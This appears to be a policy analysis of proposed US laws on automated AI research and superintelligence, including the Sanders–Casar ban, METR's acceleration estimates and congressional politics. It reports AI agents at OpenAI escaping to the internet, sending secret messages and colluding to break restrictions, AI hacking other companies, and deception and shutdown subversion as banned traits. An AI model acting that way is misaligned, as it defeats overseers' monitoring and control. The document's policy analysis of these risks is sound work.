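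METR concluded on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also possible |
| Anthropic's version of the index | 1.9 times |
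| Same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

A law that set the limit at a doubling of the pace of progress would be hard to enforce on these figures, because a company's lawyers would cite 1.4 and the government's would cite 1.9. They would also dispute how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guesses about 80 percent, so if the true pace is 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. Anthropic would then be over the limit if the law asked whether progress had doubled partly because of AI, but under it if AI had to account for the whole increase.

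Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic told METR that the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers." That concern is reasonable, but the public has to trust METR's reading of data that METR itself says had several plausible interpretations.

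Anthropic's statements show why a regulator would want to see the originals. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2," but in the private version it called it plausible that it had passed that factor, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra reports. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed from current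 ones.

METR measured people and AI systems working faster together, but neither METR nor Anthropic has reported a system that builds its successor alone. When one might exist is much less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that a simple extrapolation puts it perhaps less than a year away, assuming each gain in speed helps produce the next. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, unlike choosing a research direction.

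### Enforcing a ban

Rules about specific acts would be easier to enforce than rules about pace. Congress could, for instance, forbid AI agents to start or alter a large training run unless a named employee approves. Inspectors could compare the approvals with the computer logs. But approval can become a formality. An employee who has to review 200 changes in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

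A ban on self-improving AI would be harder to enforce against hidden work. Inspectors could easily spot a large data center, but they could not tell from its electricity use whether an AI system was designing a successor or answering customers' questions. Engineers could also present a better training method found by an AI system as their own, since it might take only a few pages to describe. Enforcement would therefore depend on evaluators inside the companies and on employees willing to report violations.

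A US law would not bind foreign developers that work abroad, and a ban might help them catch up. Anthropic argues that the world may need a credible way to coordinate a slowdown or pause in frontier development. Without one, Congress would have to decide whether the time gained justifies slowing the American industry. That time is more valuable if the US leads by a wide margin, and less valuable if its rivals can soon automate their own research.

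Some on the left distrust the companies' warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, but Wimbish and Dayen suspect that the real reason for a slowdown could be that Anthropic and OpenAI are losing money. Their suspicion is a reason to examine whether a proposed limit would benefit established companies, but it does not settle whether automated research is dangerous.

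The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that Congress take less drastic steps by requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents, and by giving CAISI at least $84 million a year. These steps would produce the information that a workable ban needs, but they would not stop a company from automating its research. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act goes further by adding a power to pause a model.

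### A joint select committee

In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposes that the House and Senate study automated AI research through a joint select committee. It considers the threat from this research serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A joint select committee draws members from both chambers for a particular task. Congress sets its powers when creating it, and these can include demanding documents, meeting in secret and writing legislation.

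Congress's existing committees divide this subject badly. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, the Kill Switch Act went to a third, and liability bills usually go to a fourth. Their Senate counterparts then have to repeat the work. A joint committee could hear the evidence once, including the parts that Anthropic kept from the public, and give both chambers the same bill. Congress can create the committee without Trump's signature, though opponents could filibuster the resolution in the Senate.

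Earlier joint committees have a mixed record. In 2011 Congress set up a joint committee of twelve, half from each party, to reduce the deficit, and promised its bill a vote in both chambers without amendments or a filibuster, but the members could not agree on a bill. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote laws from 1946 until the 1970s, but by the end critics considered it too close to the industry it oversaw. The chairs of existing committees may also resist losing control of AI legislation just as their party returns to power.

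Much would depend on whom the leaders appointed. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) contrasts an alliance of progressives and populist Republicans who want to limit AI's pace with a coalition of pragmatists from both parties who want faster adoption. A committee drawn from both groups might never agree on how to define self-improvement, let alone on whether to ban it.

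Senate Democrats are debating how to move quickly, and one senator has proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a bipartisan commission that includes people from outside government, and cites the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. Such a commission could recruit engineers who understand the technology better than most members of Congress do. But the September 11 commission took about 20 months to report. At that pace, a commission that began in January 2027 would finish in September 2028. Baird supports taking some steps before then, such as placing independent reviewers inside the companies.

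Whichever body Congress chooses will need staff who can tell whether a company's figures make sense. Congress had its own office of technology experts until Republicans under Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran 2026) proposes rebuilding it. Hiring would take time, but Congress could pay for the office through its own annual budget. The office's experts could help ordinary committees as much as a special one.

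## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Asked on the podcast *Machine Gods* how a ban on self-improving AI would work, Casar pointed to a broader bill that he and Bernie Sanders had already written, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department to decide what companies may build. Sanders and Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, and released the text on September 23. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee that month and has not moved since, according to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). It expires on January 3, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

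### What counts as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

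The text they released three weeks later is narrower. It covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

Changing the definition from AI that matches people to AI that outperforms them could decide whether a current model is legal. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). If it does, the September 3 definition would have covered Astra, but the later one would not if Astra only equals people.

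Whether a model outperforms humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator tests a frontier model on 100 kinds of mental work and finds that it outperforms the average adult on 85, a typical professional in the field on 60, and the best living expert on 20. The model beats humans at most tasks by the first two standards but not by the third. The choice of tasks matters too, since the model would do better on a list dominated by programming and mathematics than on one that included running a building site or calming a frightened patient. Congress could make the ban more predictable by requiring a comparison with the best experts and specifying who picks the tasks.

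The phrase about easy modification in the September 3 summary would make the ban much broader. Developers routinely improve a finished model by giving it new tools, letting it work longer on each problem, or running many copies as a team. A model that the regulator's test first placed outside the ban might therefore fall under it later without any new training. If Sanders uses that phrase in 2027, companies will need to know how much work counts as easy.

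A system could meet the definition based on destroying or disempowering humanity even if its abilities were narrow. A system skilled only in virology might qualify if it could design and release a sufficiently deadly virus. But nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, so a regulator would have to infer this from lesser abilities. The bill bans some of those abilities directly.

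### The ban on precursor traits

The bill would also ban systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It names six such traits. The first, as quoted by Reason, is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, and deployment would include a company's internal use.

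Other examples are an AI's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The September 3 announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also lists subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous ability.

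Several of these traits resemble things that AI systems have already done.

| Trait | Evidence from 2026 | Would a current model qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI | Probably |
| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | Break-ins at other companies by AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Yes |
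| Helping to design biological weapons | New viruses that people created with AI, according to the sponsors | Depends on how much help counts |
| Deceiving humans | Secret messages between OpenAI agents, according to the sponsors | Probably, if hiding communication counts |
| Modifying its own functions | Agents can write software, which might include the software that controls them | Depends on what counts as a function |

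Reason argues from this list that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies develop today. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who wrote in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. A defense lawyer could dispute whether doubling the speed of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but, as Reason points out, the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

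Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke enthusiastically about possible medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, which applies only to large models. A program that finds tumors in X-rays would need far less computing power, and it has none of the listed traits. But his statement does not address Reason's objection to the separate ban on precursors. Under that ban, a hospital could keep its X-ray program but might lose the general-purpose model that its researchers use to write code and search the medical literature.

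The list could also cover systems that nobody worries about. A poker program that bluffs has the capacity to deceive humans, though a court might decide that bluffing at cards could never lead to superintelligence. Congress could avoid such disputes by having the regulator set a measurable level for each trait, such as a score on a standard hacking test. The sponsors would then have to either set the levels above those of today's models, which would let companies keep selling them, or openly ban some products people already use.

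### The pause and who could end it

The pause would begin immediately and cover AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The European Union uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks.

A common way to estimate the number of operations needed to train a model is to multiply its parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of pieces of text it learns from, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 17 trillion pieces of text takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just enough for the pause to apply. Meta used nearly four times that many for its largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights it published in July 2024. The pause would therefore stop companies from training new models with as many operations as one released to the public more than two years ago.

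According to Stan, work could resume once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Read literally, full staffing would be hard to achieve, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. The newest cabinet department, Homeland Security, took over 22 existing agencies within a few months of the 2002 law that created it. An AI department could take over CAISI, but it would have to recruit many of its other experts from the companies it regulates.

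The president would also have a lot of control over the length of the pause. If the bill did become law in 2027, Trump could nominate a secretary who would issue lenient rules and declare the department ready. Senate Democrats could refuse to confirm the nominee, which might keep the pause in force for as long as the two sides disagreed. A president who wanted a long pause could get one by hiring slowly. A fixed deadline for the rules, with a vote in Congress to extend the pause, would make the length of the pause depend less on who is president.

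### Federal approval before and after training

Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, developers would have to submit a plan before starting work on a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their development and use, with advice from a board of AI experts. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

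Alder, the hypothetical company from the earlier examples, has a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, 40 times the bill's threshold. If the law took effect in March 2027, Alder would have to stop work on the model's successor. It might be able to keep selling the current model during the pause, but the ban on precursors could forbid that too. Alder's engineers use the model to write software, and if that greatly speeds up their work on the successor, the model would have a trait that the ban covers.

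To keep the model, Alder might have to remove the ability under the department's supervision. That would be difficult, because the skills that help write a shopping website also help with AI research. Alder could train the model to refuse requests about AI research, but the knowledge would probably remain in its weights, and a clever user or a little further training might draw it out.

When the department was ready, Alder would need a charter, a plan and, finally, permission to release the successor. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Alder could release a model while its verifier was still examining the company. Sanders and Casar's bill would let the government block the model before training began, when Alder had spent far less money and nobody could yet steal the model. But officials would have to judge a model that did not yet exist from Alder's predictions, which are often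 wrong about which skills a larger model will acquire.

### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

People who violated or tried to get around the pause or the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which the government technology news site MeriTalk describes as forced, permanent dissolution.

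Reason reports that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An Alder engineer who suspected that a new model could automate research, and trained it anyway, might be guilty even without wanting that result. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, reserves its prison terms of up to ten years for people who willfully defy an emergency order, who would therefore know what the government had told them to stop.

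Combining long prison terms with a definition as loose as "could lead to" would invite a constitutional challenge, because a criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that depended on whether a crime posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. The six listed traits are more specific, so a court might uphold them and strike down only the general phrase. The problem would be smaller if the department had to warn a company about a system before anyone could be prosecuted for it.

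Dissolution would be a credible threat to a company that only develops AI, but less so to Google, since closing it would also take away the email and maps that billions of people use. Prosecutors may also hesitate because they cannot undo a mistake. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court overturned three years later. Fines proportional to revenue, or a court order to sell the AI division, might deter large companies better because a judge would be more willing to impose them.

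### The case for a legal ban

Sanders and Casar argue mainly that companies are already losing control of their AI systems and should not build more powerful ones. They say more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The incident is good evidence that a leading company's monitoring failed, but weaker evidence that such agents could threaten humanity, since people did discover them.

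A ban has an advantage over laws that punish companies after an accident, because if a superintelligent system permanently escaped control, there might be no court left to award damages and no way to switch the system off. A law meant to prevent that outcome has to take effect early, while the danger is still uncertain. The same reasoning supports acting on precursors to superintelligence, since a regulator that waited for superintelligence to arrive might be too late.

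The sponsors also want to hold companies to their own promises. In an August letter to AI executives, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause when its safety procedures could not keep up, along with later commitments by Meta and OpenAI to stop development under certain conditions. Each company decides for itself when those conditions are met. Casar told reporters that relying on promises based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." A company that stops alone also risks losing customers to rivals that continue, so even a cautious executive has a reason to decide that the conditions have not been met. A law would remove that disadvantage, at least among American companies.

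Some people who build these systems support the bill, even though it could eliminate their jobs. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong," according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. These are only a few employees who chose to speak out, and their views may not represent those of most of their colleagues.

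### Lost benefits

Opponents argue that a ban would give up the benefits of more capable AI. On the day of the announcement, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, argued that such AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks "remain speculative" (ITIF, 2026). It wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

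In his December speech, Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he "would rather be safe than sorry." Casar says the country can have medical breakthroughs without superintelligence. That is probably true of many treatments, but some diseases might be too complicated for people and weaker AI to cure. A temporary pause would delay those cures, and a permanent ban could prevent them.

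If one accepts Sanders's view of the danger, simple arithmetic supports his position. Suppose a two-year pause delays treatments that would save 100,000 lives a year, so 200,000 more people die. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives on average than the delay would lose if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 40,000. But nobody can measure a probability that small, and the same calculation could justify banning almost anything that someone can imagine ending the world.

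The calculation also assumes that a pause makes extinction less likely. ITIF disputes this, arguing that a ban would do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks" because China would keep developing AI. If so, the United States would give up the benefits and still face the danger. The case for the bill therefore depends heavily on what other countries would do.

### A ban in one country

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban and would require the AI department to work with the State Department on international agreements. It also calls for export controls and coordination with allies. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits, including a ban, with President Xi Jinping of China, who was on a state visit to Washington when the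 sponsors unveiled the text.

The bill's American pause would begin even if no other country signed an agreement. How much that would help China depends on the length of the pause. If American companies were nine months ahead and stopped for 18, Chinese companies that kept up their pace would end up nine months ahead. That lead might be smaller if they depended on American chips, which the U.S. government could withhold, or on learning from new American models, which would stop coming out. A six-month pause would leave the United States ahead, but it may not be long enough to set up a cabinet department.

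Congress could make a long pause conditional on similar limits in China. That would answer much of ITIF's objection but also give the Chinese government a veto over American safety policy. Sanders could reply that somebody has to stop first, and that the United States would have little standing to ask China for a ban while American companies kept pursuing superintelligence.

Rep. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards." Both governments might accept that more easily than a permanent ban, because neither would have to give up a technology it hopes to lead in. Inspections could also build some of the trust a ban would require.

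*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) already proposes a broader agreement in detail, including draft treaty text for postponing superintelligence. It argues that humanity could probably survive disasters such as wars and biological attacks involving AI, but that a greater danger could justify stopping AI progress for a long time, perhaps decades. Postponement would allow superintelligence to be built once people know how to control it, whereas Sanders and Casar's ban is permanent, though a later Congress could repeal it.

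A few legislators abroad have similar ideas. A member of the British Parliament has proposed a bill that would restrict precursors to superintelligence, create criminal offenses and require the government to seek an international agreement, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It is a private member's bill, which seldom becomes law without the government's support, so it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about China. The campaign group ControlAI says it is also working with legislators in other countries.

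### Finding violations

The pause would be easier to enforce than the bans because large training runs use a lot of equipment. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic figure for a good recent AI chip, 10,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, and 1,000 chips would take about nine and a half months. The department could require chip sellers and cloud companies to report customers with that much computing power. It would have to watch many more companies than at the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which takes ten times as long to reach on the same chips.

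Precursor traits would be harder to detect because a model can gain them after training. A programmer might make an ordinary model good at hacking by connecting it to the right software, without a large data center. If a model that people had already downloaded turned out to have a listed trait, thousands of students and small businesses might be violating the ban on possession without knowing it. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so most of them would probably escape prison, but the department would still have to find and delete their copies.

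The comparison with nuclear weapons is least convincing on this point, because inspectors can measure how much uranium a factory has enriched, and nobody can copy a bomb the way they can copy software. The supply of equipment may be a better parallel. A country needs centrifuges or reactors to make a bomb, and an AI developer needs large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can manufacture.

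The bill's ban on funding could make it harder for companies to avoid the law by moving abroad. An American developer might train its next model in another country, but its American investors would risk prosecution if they knowingly paid for a prohibited system. That would work only if courts agreed that the law covered money spent on work outside the United States. Congress should state this clearly in the next version.

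Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary." In a September 2 op-ed, he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. His refusal to endorse the bill is a bad sign for Sanders and Casar because he shares their concern about superintelligence. They could probably win over others like him by keeping the rules on large training runs, which inspectors can check, and rewriting the ban on precursors.

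### Sanders's December speech and the bill's support

On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress." Only the president can formally declare a national emergency, as Gioino points out, so the speech had no legal effect. No vote followed it. Sanders said that AI could destroy many millions of jobs and harm democracy, privacy and children's well-being, but his greatest concern was that it could escape human control.

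Sanders relied heavily on warnings from people in the field. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and several industry leaders, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026). One of those leaders was Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who has written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement." Wang's warning supports limits on self-improvement, but someone could accept it and still reject a permanent ban.

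Sanders also compared AI with toys and restaurants. He said every state would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick, but Congress lets companies build a product that experts say could wipe out humanity. The comparison is a good argument for having a regulator but a weaker one for the ban, because health inspectors close only the restaurants that fail an inspection.

The speech was less convincing on the recent outages that disrupted banks, air travel and email. Sanders said they might be the start of a catastrophic breakdown in the country's infrastructure. The administration maintains that they were not major coordinated cyberattacks, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Even if hackers used AI to cause them, better computer security would be a more direct remedy than a ban on superintelligence.

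Giella also cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That suggests voters would not dismiss Sanders's main argument as science fiction. But the question was about danger, and many of the same people might oppose a bill that took away an AI tool they use at work.

News reports on the unveiling named only Sanders and Casar as sponsors. Other members could sign on later, but would have to do so again when the bill is reintroduced. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that progressives in Congress see the bill as a top priority for the legislature and for Democrats who may run for president. Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming senator from Michigan, has backed similar proposals, and Rep. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has called for both a pause and a ban.

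Sanders is set to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, where he can hold hearings on AI and jobs. But he will not control his own bill if it goes back to the Commerce Committee. The committees on the judiciary and on government organization may also claim jurisdiction, because the bill would create new crimes and a new cabinet department. Casar thinks his narrower bill on AI self-improvement could attract some Republicans, and it would at least avoid the dispute over a new department.

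## Ansari's call for a pause and a ban, and its support among Democrats

On November 4, 2026, the day after the midterms, Rep. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for far more than Casar's bill would do. In a post on X, she urged Democrats to make it their priority on "day 1" to pause work on advanced AI, regulate an "out of control industry," and ban artificial superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. She did not name a bill or say which systems the pause would cover or what would end it.

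The pause and the ban match the main parts of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But news reports on the bill's unveiling named only Sanders and Casar as sponsors, and Ansari did not commit in her post to supporting the version Sanders plans to introduce next year.

Democratic support for Ansari's three demands varies widely. Democrats broadly agree that AI companies need binding rules but disagree on which ones. Hakeem Jeffries, their nominee for speaker, has called for slower development. Only a few members have publicly asked for a ban.

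### Ansari's record on AI

Ansari represents Arizona's 3rd congressional district, a heavily Democratic seat in Phoenix, where she served on the city council before her election to Congress in 2024. She therefore risks less politically by taking a position that frightens investors or moderate voters than a Democrat who has just won a Republican district would.

Ansari has served on the Oversight and Natural Resources committees, but most AI bills go to other committees, such as Energy and Commerce. Oversight handles reorganizations of the federal government, so it could claim jurisdiction over part of any bill that creates an AI department. House Democrats will settle committee seats for the new Congress around January.

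In April 2026 Ansari took part in an Oversight subcommittee roundtable on AI and American power. She raised the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran, AI's heavy energy use and its possible effects on the climate, according to Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, founder of the technology think tank ITIF, answered that he did not think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to pay for more safety research.

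By mid-September Ansari's focus had shifted to international rules for AI. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had just quit his research job at Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that Coxon had given up his equity in the company to speak out, and that several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. On September 14 Ansari was collecting signatures for a letter asking Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules, according to *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026).

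More than 40 House Democrats signed the letter, according to Blog for Arizona's *With Trump Saying the Danger of AI Running Amok is a Hoax* (2026), a post on a liberal website that quotes the letter at length. The letter urges Trump to negotiate with allies such as the European Union and with competitors, above all China. It proposes direct lines of communication and ways to verify compliance, modeled on Cold War arrangements with the Soviet Union, to keep AI from escalating a crisis. It seeks international agreement on AI's role in controlling nuclear and chemical weapons, producing deadly viruses and authorizing military strikes. It also calls for shared methods for testing advanced models and reporting incidents.

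The letter calls for "strategic restraint," but none of its four immediate priorities is a pause or a ban. It also argues, on commercial grounds, that common standards would stop less careful foreign rivals from undercutting American developers. Many members could sign such a letter without wanting American companies to stop work, so the 40 signatures don't show that 40 members support Ansari's November demands.

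Seven weeks after asking the president to negotiate restraint with other countries, Ansari asked Congress to impose it at home. In her post, she did not say whether an American pause should wait for China, the main question that opponents of the Sanders–Casar bill raise. Congress could reconcile her two positions by passing a short pause and extending it if the talks made progress.

Ansari has continued to discuss the subject, including in a November 30 interview with the commentator Wajahat Ali about the political power of AI companies and the cost of living. Ali (2026), in *How Can Dems Take on the AI Broligarchy and Fight for Affordability?*, describes her as believing that AI is dangerous and that people must understand it before companies release it on the country. This supports a pause better than a permanent ban, because understanding can improve. Justifying a permanent ban would require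 the further claim that nobody will ever understand superintelligence well enough to build it safely.

Her November post got attention partly because technology shares fell the next day. Rossmann (2026), in *Arizona Rep. Ansari Accused Of Tanking Shaky Stock Market With Tweet*, writes that it "sent shockwaves through the tech sector," but also reports that analysts warned against blaming the wider decline on one post. Investors had just learned that Democrats would control both chambers, which explains the decline much better than a post by a first-term House member. Rossmann adds that unnamed Democratic operatives fear a backlash over pension funds, which own many technology shares. A pause that cut the value of teachers' and electricians' pensions would be awkward for a party that depends on unions.

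### What members have signed

Ansari's September letter was one of several that members of Congress wrote about AI around that time. The number of signatures on each letter is a rough measure of support for its requests.

| Bill or letter | Known supporters | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 2 sponsors named at its unveiling | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
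| Ansari's letter to Trump | More than 40 House Democrats | Negotiate a global framework for AI |
| House letter on diplomacy with China | 26 House Democrats | Talk to China about AI |
| Senate letter to Trump | 17 senators | Negotiate a formal agreement with China on AI guardrails |
| Letter to Speaker Mike Johnson | 107 House Democrats | Cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards |

Adding these numbers together could overstate the number of signers, since the same person could sign several letters. A member who signs a letter to a Republican speaker also risks little, because the speaker will probably ignore it, whereas a cosponsor has to defend the text of a bill to donors and voters at home.

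The largest letter, dated September 16, asked Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) lists Ted Lieu and Lori Trahan among the four members who led it. About half of the House Democrats at the time signed, so support for AI safeguards clearly extended beyond the left. But the letter did not ask for a ban, and its request for votes was broad enough that members who favor quite different bills could support it. It also gave Democrats a chance to criticize Republicans for leaving Washington seven weeks before an election. Johnson signaled the same day that the recess would go ahead.

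Even if all 107 had wanted a ban, they would have needed 111 more votes to pass one in the House. Some of them will also have left Congress by January.

Trahan and Lieu appeared at a press conference that day with Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California. All four belong to the House AI Caucus, and each said that voluntary audits run by the companies are not enough. Trahan and Lieu's joint appearance, three months after Lieu's commission rejected Trahan's draft bill, suggests that the two sides can cooperate on outside testing. Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) presents the group's letter to House leaders as a bipartisan effort.

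Diplomacy has support across the widest political range. Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate standards with Xi Jinping for developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. In the House, Gregory Meeks of New York, Ami Bera of California and Jacobs led a letter urging AI diplomacy with China, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

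The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group of House centrists, wrote to Trump as he met Xi Jinping. Its AI working group wanted the two countries to coordinate on testing and incident reports, and wanted clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. Ansari could find Republican partners for that part of her September letter, but the centrists also wanted to strengthen America's technological lead, which would be hard during a pause.

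### What the party's leaders want

Jeffries has come closer to Ansari's position than most party leaders come to a demand from the left. In a television interview on September 13, he said that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" on AI and that he wanted decisive action to "slow down the pace of development" and make sure AI was proceeding safely, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). He added that the companies' chief executives had recently acknowledged the need, but he did not say how Congress should slow development.

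A slowdown can be much milder than a pause. A company that releases a major model every nine months instead of every six has slowed down without stopping. A law could produce that delay by requiring three months of outside testing before each release. Jeffries could therefore keep his word by passing a strict version of the FRONTIER Act, without scheduling a vote on what Ansari wants.

People who want to slow AI disagree about how much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation to slow advanced AI, but safety experts warned that it would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar said on December 1 that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." If Congress took up Amodei's proposal, members like Casar and Ansari would have to decide whether to accept it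 as a first step or oppose it as a substitute for a ban.

Chuck Schumer has said his priority for 2027 is the energy costs of data centers, which is compatible with faster AI development as long as the companies pay for the power. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which received the Sanders bill in September. In October she published a framework that calls for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts, according to Hashim and Irwin. If Sanders's next bill goes to the same committee, it will compete with the chair's own plan.

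Some senior Democrats doubt that the danger is so great. The top Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and complained that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, partly to save other committees' staff the work of learning about it. If such skeptics become chairs in January, they could quietly delay a pause.

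The House Democratic AI commission may give a clearer sign of what the leadership will support. Lieu leads the commission with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. He said in June that it would have a framework to propose to Jeffries "by the end of the year," Roll Call reported. Jeffries could publish the framework, turn it into a bill or set it aside.

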